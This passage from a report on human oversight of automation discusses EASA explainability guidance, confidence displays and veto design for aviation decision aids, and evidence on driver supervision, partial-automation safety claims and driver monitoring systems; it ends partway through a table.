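Under EXP-13, developers should fit the level of detail in an explanation to four things: the difficulty of the task, the time available, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. The first three are easy to defend. A difficult task may need more explanation than a simple one, a crew with smoke in the cabin has no time for a long explanation, and a novice needs reasons that an expert can work out alone. On trust, EASA observes that a user who trusts the system might accept a less detailed explanation, while one with little trust might ask for more detail.

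This is a plausible description of what people want but a risky design rule, because the people who trust a system most may also check it least. Suppose the full explanation gives the age of the runway data and the short version doesn't. If a trusting captain gets the short version and opens the full one 5% of the time, the clue that a runway notice is stale will be on the screen only one time in 20. The captain then notices fewer errors, trusts the app more, and has even less reason to open the full version.

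EASA's position has some merit. Detail takes attention to read, as the concept paper acknowledges, and a crew that has to read familiar reasoning on every flight may learn to skip the whole panel. A user's trust may also rest on real knowledge of the system, but that expertise already justifies the shorter version. Considering trust as well makes a difference only when it exceeds what the user knows.

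EASA also discusses explanations largely as a way to build trust, and notes that a warning about a malfunction will not do so. Such a warning is among the most useful explanations for oversight, because users should trust a malfunctioning system less.

The problem is smaller if users can hide the system's reasoning but not its limits. A pilot who knows the system could hide the weights and scoring steps, but the age of the data, the factors left out and any warning about operating conditions would stay on the screen for everyone. In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA wrote that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. The paper does not list the user's trust as a reason for less detail, but it is too short for that omission to show a change of policy.

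EXP-14 raises a similar difficulty. EASA describes three ways to set the level of detail: the designer chooses a default, the user chooses in advance, or the system adapts to the situation within limits set by the designer. A pilot who reduces the detail on a quiet flight may forget having done so by the time something goes wrong. Automatic adaptation avoids that problem, but it changes the screen's layout just when the pilot needs to find something quickly.

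### When to explain

An explanation has to fit within the time the person has to notice, judge, choose and act. EASA accepts that in a time-critical situation an explanation may not help until afterwards. In a resolution advisory, for example, the crew hears "climb" without a reason and can study the encounter later.

EASA wants the system to inform the crew before it takes an action that will affect how they conduct the flight. Its example is a system that can lower the undercarriage. Lowered wheels add a lot of drag, so the crew should know beforehand, whether or not they have to acknowledge the message. Advance notice also avoids startling them. Information about longer-term strategy can come while the system is acting.

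Showing explanations only on request, under EXP-16, keeps the screen uncluttered. But people ask only if they already suspect something, which also limited the chatbot in the Telluride simulator. An explanation that could reveal an unsuspected error therefore has to appear without a request.

EASA also counts training as a form of explanation. A pilot who has learned how the system works can often explain its behaviour, which EASA calls latent explainability. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, however, argues that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow such a system's reasoning unless the system also explains itself. Training probably works for facts that stay the same, such as the app having no traffic data, but pilots can't learn from it why one airport outscored another today.

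### Describing the problem or naming the action

A display can describe a problem and leave the response to the pilot, or it can name the response. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared the two in a simulator experiment on icing, which Bragg and colleagues summarise. Ice on the wing or the tail can make an aircraft stall, and treating one kind of stall as the other makes things worse. A pilot lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall, but generally has to pull back to recover from a tail stall.

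The 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tail and four with none. One group had no aid, and another had a status display that showed where the ice was. The third had a "command" display that showed them what to do, though this was really a recommendation because they could ignore it. Both displays were right 70% of the time.

Accurate information from either display improved performance, and inaccurate information from either left pilots worse off than those with no aid. A chart in the summary puts the frequency of stalls at 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. If those are shares of icing encounters, an aid that is right 70% of the time produces stalls in:

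0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%

That is more than the 30% among pilots with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to do as well with it as without it. It might have to be right even more often, since pilots would probably follow a more accurate aid more readily when it was wrong.

Bragg and colleagues conclude that status displays lead to fewer errors than command displays when the information is wrong. They suggest using a command display for urgent problems, such as a stall, and a status display where a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the pilot has more time. But a stall close to the ground is urgent and a wrong response can kill everyone aboard, so their advice supports both displays. The choice then has to depend on how reliable the aid is. An aid that is wrong three times in ten should not tell the pilot what to do in that situation,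 however little time there is.

The status display is easier to justify for a diversion, where the crew usually has minutes. A wrong diagnosis still leads to a wrong response almost as surely as a wrong instruction does, but the pilot has one more chance to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit how the aircraft is behaving.

### What a confidence figure is worth

The aid in that experiment was right 70% of the time overall, but that figure gave pilots little help in deciding whether to believe it on a particular approach. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether showing pilots an aid's current confidence would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches with a neural-network icing aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw its confidence level at each moment.

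The pilots who saw updated confidence information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This may be the most useful result, because it shows that pilots kept overseeing the advice after acting on it. However, no group flew without the aid, so the experiment can't show whether an unreliable aid with a confidence display is better than no aid.

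Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people need to adjust how much they rely on a system as its performance fluctuates or conflicts with other information. Zhang and colleagues' review finds confidence figures more promising than explanations, but only if the figures are well calibrated, which is often hard.

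A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so nine in ten recommendations marked 90% should be correct. Suppose three apps each make 1,000 recommendations and get 880 right. A captain has time to check 200 of them, picks those with the lowest confidence, and catches every error among them.

| App | Marked 95% | Marked 60% | Errors caught in 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
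| A | 800, of which 760 are right | 200, of which 120 are right | 80 of 120 |
| B | 800, of which 700 are right | 200, of which 180 are right | 20 of 120 |
| C | None: it marks all 1,000 as 88% | None | About 24 of 120 |

App A's figures are calibrated and direct the captain to two-thirds of the errors. App B's figures are worse than none, because the captain would catch more errors by checking 200 recommendations at random. App C is perfectly calibrated, but its figure never changes, so it can't help the captain choose which recommendations to check. A good confidence display has to be calibrated and also separate doubtful recommendations from safe ones.

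Calibration is also hard to verify. If an app has marked 200 recommendations as 95% certain and 190 were right, its true success rate could plausibly be from 91% to 97%. Diversions are rare, so one airline might take years to collect 200 cases.

For diversions, a deeper problem is that the confidence figure has no clear meaning. An icing aid can be right or wrong, because ice is either on the tail or not. But "Hanover, 94%" could mean that Hanover scores highest on the data in the table, that a panel of captains would choose it, or that the flight will end well there. The assistant in the Hamburg scenario could have shown 100% in the first sense without any information about the traffic. Ranges for specific quantities, such as fuel on arrival of 2.8 to 3.4 tonnes, are more useful because a pilot knows what they refer to and can compare them with the fuel gauge on the way.

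### Showing when the system is out of its depth

Confidence figures are least dependable outside the conditions a system was designed for. For example, a system that infers ice from an aircraft's loss of performance, as in the icing project, can mistake other causes for ice. Simulations showed that downdraughts in long atmospheric waves, 8 to 24 kilometres from crest to crest, can reduce performance much as icing does. Differences in how the aircraft responds to its controls may help distinguish the two, but an aid not trained on such waves might report ice with high confidence in clear air.

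A separate monitor should therefore check whether conditions are still inside the operational design domain. Under EXP-19, the developer should warn the user of unsafe conditions in time for the user to act. A warning such as "No icing estimate: airspeed sensor disagreement" is more useful than "AI degraded" because it identifies which output the pilot should disregard and where the trouble is.

EXP-18 adds a procedure for each warning, which designers can easily forget. If the app's confidence drops to 60%, the crew needs to know whether to ignore the ranking, verify it or call the airline. Without a procedure, two crews will treat the same figure differently, and each may do what it was already inclined to do. The airline also has to choose the threshold for the warning, balancing missed dangers against false alarms. If the monitor flags half of all flights as unusual, crews will soon stop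 reading its warnings.

### Designs that make people think first

Explanations and confidence figures help only people who use them. Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before the advice can influence them. Zhang and colleagues' review describes showing the advice only after the user has made an initial choice, delaying it, and making the user wait before moving on to the next task. These methods increase engagement, but users like them less and get no help while they decide.

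A small calculation shows what independent judgement can add. Suppose a captain working alone picks a sound airport in 90% of diversions, the app does so in 95%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 diversions:

- both are right in 855
- only the app is right in 95
- only the captain is right in 45
- both are wrong in 5

A crew that always follows the app makes 50 errors. A crew that decides first and then compares finds 140 cases in which exactly one of the two is wrong. If it resolves 80% of those correctly, it makes 28 errors in those cases and five more where both were wrong, for a total of 33. If it always defers to the app when they disagree, it still makes 50 errors and takes longer. In this example, deciding first reduces errors if the crew investigates disagreements well enough to resolve more than 68% of them correctly. The benefit also depends on the crew's and the app's errors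 being unrelated, and they are related if the captain and the app rely on the same outdated runway list.

Hints without a ranking are meant to help the user while avoiding the bias. Zhang and colleagues cite a tool for pathologists that marks regions of an image that might contain a tumour, without showing how the model classified them. Its designers set the threshold to miss as little as possible, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the marked regions can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear too, but has to check many harmless regions. A tool proposed for diagnosing sepsis suggests laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty about a patient. A cockpit equivalent might suggest asking the controller about traffic at Hanover.

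The pathologists' tool would be harder to copy in a diversion app, because an airport can be a poor choice for reasons that aren't in the data, whereas a tumour, if there is one, is somewhere in the image. What the app highlights can also steer the pilot, as the red braking reports at Berlin did.

Editable criteria are a milder form of forcing, because the crew can choose to say what matters before or after seeing the ranking. They add little burden when nobody uses them, but a crew can misuse them to move a favourite airport up the ranking.

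How long the app should wait before showing its ranking depends on the time available. A captain with two hours of fuel loses nothing important by taking three minutes to choose an airport before seeing the ranking. If there is smoke in the cabin, those three minutes could be fatal, and the app should show its best option immediately. A fixed delay can't suit both cases, so the crew needs a quick way to skip it, although some crews will skip it every time.

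### Making refusal practical

A person who judges the advice to be wrong must be able to reject it. EASA asks that a system request a cross-check from its user when procedures require one, much as two pilots check each other's actions. EASA also asks that Level 2A systems give feedback early enough for the user to double-check or veto.

A veto button formally meets that requirement, but people can use it effectively only if four conditions hold. The display has to show what will happen if the person does nothing, and when. Refusing should take no more effort than accepting. The person should know what the system will do after a refusal, because stopping one action leaves the vehicle doing something else. And the system shouldn't repeat a refused proposal unless something has changed, or people will eventually accept it to stop the prompts.

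Suppose a system will send a new route to the autopilot in 20 seconds unless the crew objects. If a controller calls and the exchange takes 15 seconds, the crew has five seconds left to read the route. A "hold" button would help by stopping the countdown, which turns action by exception into action by consent for that proposal. But the proposal can become outdated during the hold, so the system has to recalculate before carrying it out and point out anything that has changed.

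The remote-tower prototype in HAIKU shows why the time allowed for a veto has to match the task. The controller remains in charge, but the assistant can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. This is reasonable for a repetitive task where a late veto does little harm, but would be much harder to justify for an instruction that puts an aircraft on an occupied runway.

### Redesigning a diversion screen

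A diversion app might open with "RECOMMENDED" above one airport, a confidence figure of 94%, the reason "best overall score" and a large green button marked "Accept", with the other airports lower down. The captain can read this screen quickly but has almost nothing to check.

| Original | Redesign | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking appears first | A map and table appear first, and the ranking follows once the crew enters a choice or presses "Rank now" | The crew forms its own view | Slower, with less help for a crew that has no idea where to go |
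| "94% confidence" | Ranges for fuel and arrival time, and the age of each data source | The crew can check each figure | More to read, and no single number to compare |
| "Best overall score" | The two facts that most separate this airport from the next one | Checking takes seconds | It leaves out most of the calculation |
| No mention of limits | A line that always shows: "Not considered: traffic, ground handling" | It prompts the crew to ask | Crews may stop seeing a line that never changes |
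| Red for every missed criterion | Red only for problems that rule an airport out | Trivial faults do not steer the choice | Several small problems together may escape notice |
| A large "Accept" button | "Use", "Hold" and "Reject" at equal size, with the next option ready | Refusing is as easy as accepting | A little more time to accept good advice |

Now suppose the long runway at the top-ranked airport closed overnight. The captain, choosing first, also picks that airport because it is close and has a hospital, so the match with the app looks like confirmation and doesn't expose the error. The age of the data might, since the display always shows "runway notices: 14 hours old" beside the airport, even when the captain has hidden other details. A procedure tells crews to confirm any runway notice older than six hours, and a call to the airline reveals the closure.

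In a cabin fire, the captain presses "Rank now" and returns to the old screen, with the limits still showing. This brings back the risk of backward reasoning, but hesitating would be more dangerous. Even the first table isn't neutral, because it has to list the airports in some order, and sorting by flying time favours the nearest.

The redesign leaves out parts of HAIKU's broader list. No change to the screen can ensure that somebody updates the runway database or that crews have practised with a wrong recommendation. HAIKU's diversion prototype also considers passengers' connections and lets the crew negotiate with the AI. Considering more factors would shorten the "Not considered" line, and the developer would have to revise that line with every update, or it would falsely reassure crews.

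### Redesigning a lane-change prompt

The lane-changing car needs a different solution, because its driver has only seconds to respond and should be looking at the road. Suppose the original prompt is a chime and the words "Changing lane" on the centre screen, and the car moves two seconds later unless the driver touches "Cancel". The driver has to look away from the mirror to read the message, and learns what the car will do but not why.

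Adding the reason, "slow lorry ahead", would let the driver judge whether the manoeuvre is worthwhile. It would not show whether the manoeuvre is safe, and a sensible reason may make the driver less inclined to look. The driver needs both the reason and a prompt to check behind.

A "next lane clear" message can be true when it appears and dangerously wrong before the lane change ends. Suppose the car's rear sensors reach 80 metres and the lane change takes five seconds. A motorcycle just beyond their range, closing at 15 metres per second, would arrive in just over five seconds, and a car closing at 30 metres per second would arrive in under three. A confidence figure would be no better, since nobody can interpret 92% in the time available.

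The redesigned prompt appears low in the driver's forward view and reads "Slow lorry ahead. Check mirror, then signal to pass." The car stays in its lane until the driver moves the indicator stalk. This changes the system from action by exception to action by consent, which is easy to justify because staying behind a lorry is safe and only delays the driver. Ignoring the prompt counts as refusing it, and it disappears after eight seconds. If dirt covers a rear sensor, the car doesn't offer the manoeuvre and displays "Lane change unavailable: rear sensor blocked".

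Requiring the driver to confirm each lane change with the indicator stalk adds an action every time and means spending some time behind lorries. Some drivers will find the prompts annoying and switch the feature off. Others will learn to move the stalk without looking, and the car will register that as consent. The car could require a glance at the mirror before accepting the signal, but a driver can glance at the mirror and still miss a motorcycle.

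The driver must also be able to refuse after the manoeuvre has begun. Until the car crosses the line, pushing the stalk back can return it to the middle of its lane. Once it is halfway across, the gap behind the lorry may have closed, and an automatic return could cause the collision the driver is trying to avoid. The driver must then be able to steer or brake against the system with little force, and the system must give way at once. Because so little force is needed, a hand resting heavily on the wheel can also interrupt a lane change that was going well.

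## How drivers behave when the car advises or steers

A driver who ignores a mistaken lane change that the car makes by itself can crash within seconds, whereas ignoring a suggestion to change lanes only delays the driver slightly.

### Advice the driver can ignore

A navigation instruction is a recommendation when the driver is steering. A wrong turn usually wastes only a few minutes, so few drivers check each instruction, and most of the time they are right not to. In rare cases, following a wrong instruction can be fatal. In 2022, a man in Hickory, North Carolina, died after driving off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family sued Google, alleging that he was following its map on a dark night and that there were no barriers across the road.

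This is a doubtful case of commission error. If the family's account is right, the driver had almost no evidence that the advice was wrong, and only the people maintaining the map or the road could have caught the error. A driver who passes a "road closed" sign because the map shows a way through is a clearer example of commission error.

A car can go from advising a speed to setting it without the driver noticing much difference. If the cruise control adopts the limit shown on the dashboard, a misread sign changes the car's speed unless the driver steps in. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is an SAE Level 2 system that works on city streets and motorways, and it can exceed the limit to keep up with traffic. *Article 39*, Tesla's case to European regulators, reports that FSD drove no faster than the median surrounding traffic in 98% of the high-speed cases it sampled. This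 suggests that the car keeps to the speed of the traffic around it, but a driver who wants to obey the limit has to overrule the car when it exceeds the limit.

Collision warnings have a better safety record. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research body funded by US insurers, most drivers who use blind-spot warnings, lane departure prevention and automatic emergency braking leave them on all the time, because they are unobtrusive until something goes wrong. Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with neither. *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (IIHS, 2026) describes a newer study of Mazdas, which found that the benefits grow as carmakers combine such features. But the Nissan figure doesn't show how well drivers respond to warnings, because the car brakes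 by itself if they don't.

Some cars ask the driver to confirm a lane change, while Tesla's FSD starts many of them itself. Tesla analysed 513 million FSD lane changes in North America and found that the driver monitoring system had issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of them. That is nearly 13 million lane changes shortly after a sign of inattention, and drivers who got no warning may not have checked the mirror. In European tests, over 90% of drivers made at least one check before the car crossed the line. However, they were driving Tesla's engineering vehicles, and looking at the car's screen counted as a check. A better test would compare ordinary owners who confirm each lane change with owners who don't.

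### Watching the obstacle and still hitting it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied what happens when a driver is looking at a hazard that the car won't avoid. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers used highly reliable automation that needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Across two of the experiments, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

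*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes those two experiments in more detail. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h and did not brake for the object or warn the driver. Drivers could glimpse the object when it was about 11 seconds away, but the car in front then hid it until it was about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. A car braking hard from 70 km/h needs roughly 24 metres to stop, so a driver who relied on the brakes had a little under two seconds to start braking.

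The researchers had told all the drivers that the system had limits and that they must intervene when necessary. Sixty of the 76 had classroom training, which included examples such as objects in the lane. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, in the group that had to hold the wheel, their hands on it. Holding the wheel did not change how soon drivers responded or how many crashed.

The drivers who crashed differed from the others in what they expected, and almost all of them (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation crashed. Drivers gave these answers after the event, so those who had crashed may have reported more trust to explain why they had done nothing. But the response times also fit the view that trust played a part, since drivers with high trust generally responded later or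 not at all.

Some people driving by hand would probably also hit an object that appeared so suddenly, so the 28% can't all be attributed to automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual and automated driving in a simulator. With automation steering, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and with less time to spare. The researchers found only one isolated difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, and suspected that it was due to chance. The delay therefore seems to occur mostly between seeing the hazard and acting on it.

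### What changes over weeks of use

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports two studies run on public roads with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each lasted a month, so unlike a half-hour on a test track, they could show how habits develop.

In the first study, 29 volunteers spent a month driving a Volvo S90 whose Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted on highways. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and may do so on easy stretches where they would be more distracted anyway, so the system may not have caused the whole difference.

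An earlier study of the same Volvo system found a similar change. Drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as they were at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

In the second of the 2024 studies, 14 people new to partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Around half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel.

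Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per mile rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how to keep the reminders from escalating, but they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the warnings. The percentages are rough because there were only 14 drivers, one of whom caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to count prompt responses as evidence that drivers are supervising the car.

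### Systems that drive on city streets

Drivers can use city-street systems for most of a journey, which could make these habits matter more. Several of the 17 FSD users interviewed for *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) put their usage at 90% or more. IIHS, by contrast, found that most drivers use highway systems only occasionally.

More use also gives drivers more chances to lose track of whether the system is on. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used FSD for years before crashing into oncoming traffic in 2026. According to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, he wrongly assumed it was on and bent down to pick up his phone.

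A driver can also switch the system off by accident. One user quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it very hard to show Autopilot that their hands were on the wheel without sometimes disengaging it. A safeguard that requires drivers to nudge the wheel can create a new risk if they don't notice that the nudge turned off the assistance.

### How long it takes to regain control

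Many experiments measure the time between a takeover request and the driver's response. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite earlier research in which non-urgent takeovers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 57 metres in the shorter time and 771 in the longer. A single average is therefore a poor basis for design, because safety depends on the slow drivers and on whether they understand the situation once they have taken over.

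With partial automation, the car often issues no takeover request, so the driver has to notice the problem and decide to intervene. To study this on real roads, Wang and Zhou collected data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They selected 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights. In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers had begun to act before the system disengaged.

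Taking over did not immediately make the situation safer. Wang and Zhou studied 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

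Suppose the gap is 40 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, so the driver has four seconds. If braking takes 1.2 seconds to have any effect, the gap shrinks to 28 metres and the time to 2.8 seconds, even though the driver was right to brake. The finding therefore shows that a car should keep its emergency protection working through the handover, not that drivers made matters worse.

The recordings come from cars with an openpilot-based system, an add-on that can drive the car or record its factory system, so the owners may be unusually interested in automation. The data also start from disengagements, so they would not include a driver who should have taken over but never did.

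### Three failures and their remedies

Drivers can fail to supervise a car in three ways: they may look away from the road, look at the road without paying attention, or see a hazard and wrongly believe the car will deal with it.

| Failure | Example | Remedy that fits | Remedy that misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes off the road | Reading a message as traffic ahead stops | A prompt to look up, triggered by where the driver is looking | A lesson on the system's limits |
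| Attention elsewhere | Facing the road while thinking about work | Regular involvement in steering or decisions | A prompt to look at the road |
| Wrong belief about the car | Seeing an obstacle and waiting for the car to brake | Practice with a failure, or a car that can avoid the obstacle | A rule to hold the wheel |

Looking away from the road is the behavior best established as dangerous. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) states that two seconds with eyes off the road doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. Reminders help drivers keep their eyes on the road, as they did on the Swedish track.

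A wandering mind is harder to detect and correct. Letting drivers steer without switching the system off may help. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* surveyed owners of Ford and Nissan systems, which stayed on when the driver adjusted the steering, and of General Motors and Tesla systems, which stopped centring the car. Owners whose systems stopped were less ready to take the wheel in tense situations. However, they were responding to video clips, and people who choose different brands may differ in other ways, so the remedy needs a test on the road.

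Drivers in the track experiments kept their wrong beliefs despite instructions and classroom training. Experiencing a failure somewhere safe might work better, since people in the early laboratory studies paid attention again after noticing failures. But one demonstration can't cover every kind of failure, and its effect may fade after months of smooth driving. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either avoid relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is still in charge.

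The failures also overlap. Shanahan took his eyes off the road because he wrongly believed FSD was on. A clear signal whenever the system switches off would address that cause, since a prompt to look up would come only after he had bent down. On the track, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road in the half-hour before, although they were looking at the object when they hit it. They may have missed cues that would have corrected their expectations.

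### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

These systems could make driving safer overall even if they leave drivers more distracted, because keeping the car in its lane and at a safe distance may prevent more crashes than the inattention causes.

The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, looked for such a benefit in insurance claims. Emergency braking and collision warnings reduced claims for damage to other vehicles by 8% in Nissan Rogues and 13% in BMWs and Minis. Partial automation brought no further statistically significant reduction for either group. The claims don't show whether the system was on, and they include many low-speed bumps that a highway system could not prevent, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit.

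*Convenience or safety system?* (2024), by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS, examined police-reported crashes of the kinds that partial automation might prevent. Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 54% fewer for those with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. But the advantage was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use partial automation. The equipped cars were also more likely to have good headlights, and the differences were greatest in the dark. The paper found no significant benefit from BMW's system either.

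Tesla reports a much larger benefit. It told European regulators that Teslas using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This comparison is far better than the one behind the Tesla finance chief's 2025 claim that FSD is ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* found that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with a national rate that included any crash in which a vehicle was towed, an error that alone inflated the claim threefold. The national average also includes many old cars without modern safety features. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called the statistics misleading marketing.

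Phil Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, compares Teslas using FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, instead of with the US average. Teslas travel 8.9 million miles between major collisions with FSD on, compared with 5 million when driven manually with those features and a US average of 1.5 million. Changing the baseline reduces FSD's advantage from 5.9 times to 1.8. Tesla agrees that comparing cars within its own fleet is the most valid method, and maintains that the benefit is clear on that basis too.

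Even within one fleet, the mix of roads differs between FSD and manual driving. In 2025, highways made up 63% of FSD miles in North America but 46% of manual miles in Teslas with active safety features. If collisions were three times as common per mile off the highway and FSD made no difference to safety, FSD would still appear to have 17% fewer collisions per mile overall. Tesla avoids this error by comparing each type of road separately, but acknowledges that it does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation.

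Weather illustrates how much these gaps could matter. Suppose 10% of driving takes place in conditions that make a collision five times as likely, and drivers always switch FSD off in them. If FSD covers only a small share of all miles, it would appear about 29% safer without preventing a single collision. This bias is substantial but would not by itself explain a difference of 40% to 69%. Differences between owners could add to the bias, as could Tesla's rule of attributing a crash to FSD only if the system was active in the five seconds before it, whereas the federal reporting window is 30 seconds.

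| Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims, Nissan and BMW | No further reduction from partial automation | No record of whether it was on |
| Police-reported crashes, Nissan | 62% fewer, against 54% without steering support | Same advantage on slow roads; better headlights |
| FSD against manually driven Teslas | 40% to 69% fewer major collisions | No control for weather, traffic or time of day |
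| FSD against the US average | Up to ten times safer | Different crash definitions; older cars |

Tesla's newer European figures have the same problem. Thai (2026) reports the company's claim of 5.2 times fewer collisions than with manual driving over 65 million kilometres in five countries. Tesla's earlier European tests recorded no collisions due to FSD's performance in 793,000 miles, but a manually driven Tesla would probably also go that far without a major collision.

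All these figures measure the car and driver together, so a low collision rate is not evidence that the driver could safely stop watching. If a driver brakes at the last second for a pedestrian FSD has missed, the collision never happens and FSD's record improves. Former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had seen recordings of such cases.

In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), called partial automation primarily a convenience. She was opening the NTSB's 2026 hearing on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Her evidence for this view was the same IIHS study that Koopman cited, so their agreement adds little independent support. IIHS's president, David Harkey, compared the systems to power windows in 2024, but WTOP's *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still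 years out* (2026) quotes him as saying they "can also have a positive safety benefit".

The evidence of a safety benefit is much stronger for emergency braking than for partial automation. IIHS's study covers cars from 2013 to 2019, so it can't rule out a benefit from newer systems, and Tesla's data are too poorly controlled to establish one. A carmaker could test for a benefit more convincingly by releasing the feature to randomly chosen owners first and comparing their crash rate with that of owners still waiting for it. The comparison would include all crashes, whether or not the system was on.

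### Names and advertising

Drivers' ideas of what their cars can do vary widely by system. In a 2022 IIHS survey reported by Automotive Fleet, 53% of users of General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

The names may contribute, but the systems and their owners also differ. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, while the ProPILOT version in the survey did not. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* notes that most Super Cruise owners were over 50 and Autopilot owners tended to be younger. An earlier survey by Eric Teoh, an IIHS researcher, isolated the effect of names better because it asked roughly 2,000 drivers about five product names without describing the systems. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would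 be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with no more than 33% for any other name.

Advertising can suggest that a system does much more than its name implies. Streetsblog (2022) quotes IIHS's description of Super Cruise commercials in which drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song. The Associated Press reported that, at the NTSB hearing, Homendy showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed. Tesla has called FSD "a guardian angel", and Elon Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that the company would soon "allow you to text and drive". Tesla still requires active supervision in the small print on its website.

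In a survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists, two-thirds thought that advertising overstates what driver-assistance systems can do, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). A brake manufacturer paid for the survey, which measured professional opinion, not the effect of advertisements on drivers.

More accurate names and advertisements would probably give buyers a better first idea of what a system can do, but they may do less to correct the expectations drivers form on the road. The drivers on the Swedish track had heard exactly what the system could not do, but after half an hour of smooth driving, more than a quarter of them waited too long for it to act.

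## How driver monitoring works and what it misses

Instructions and training did not prepare every driver on the Swedish test track to brake, so a carmaker that relies on the driver to supervise needs a way to tell when the driver has stopped. A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive, and warns the driver if not. It infers attention from something that usually goes with it, such as a hand turning the wheel or eyes pointing at the road, because no sensor in a car measures attention directly.

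### From sensor to warning

Ford's BlueCruise, an SAE Level 2 system, has a hands-free mode for mapped motorways and a hands-required mode for most other roads with lane markings. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how the hands-free mode monitored drivers in a 2022 Mustang Mach-E:

1. A camera on the steering column films the driver's face, and software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing.
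2. The software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central screen, a side window or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
3. A timer runs while the gaze is anywhere else.
4. After five seconds, the car shows a warning on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If the driver is already looking at the panel, the chime comes three seconds later.
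5. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a signal the driver can feel.
6. Finally, the car brakes, either to 10 km/h or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines.

The last step carries its own risk, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle for the drivers behind it.

In the hands-required mode, the car also measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel, and gives a first warning after 15 seconds without any. Some other cars have a touch sensor in the rim instead. Many systems also have a lockout, which stops a driver who has ignored several warnings from using the feature for a while.

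### What each signal leaves out

Every one of these signals can pass an inattentive driver and flag an attentive one.

| Signal | Inattentive driver it can pass | Attentive driver it can flag |
|---|---|---|
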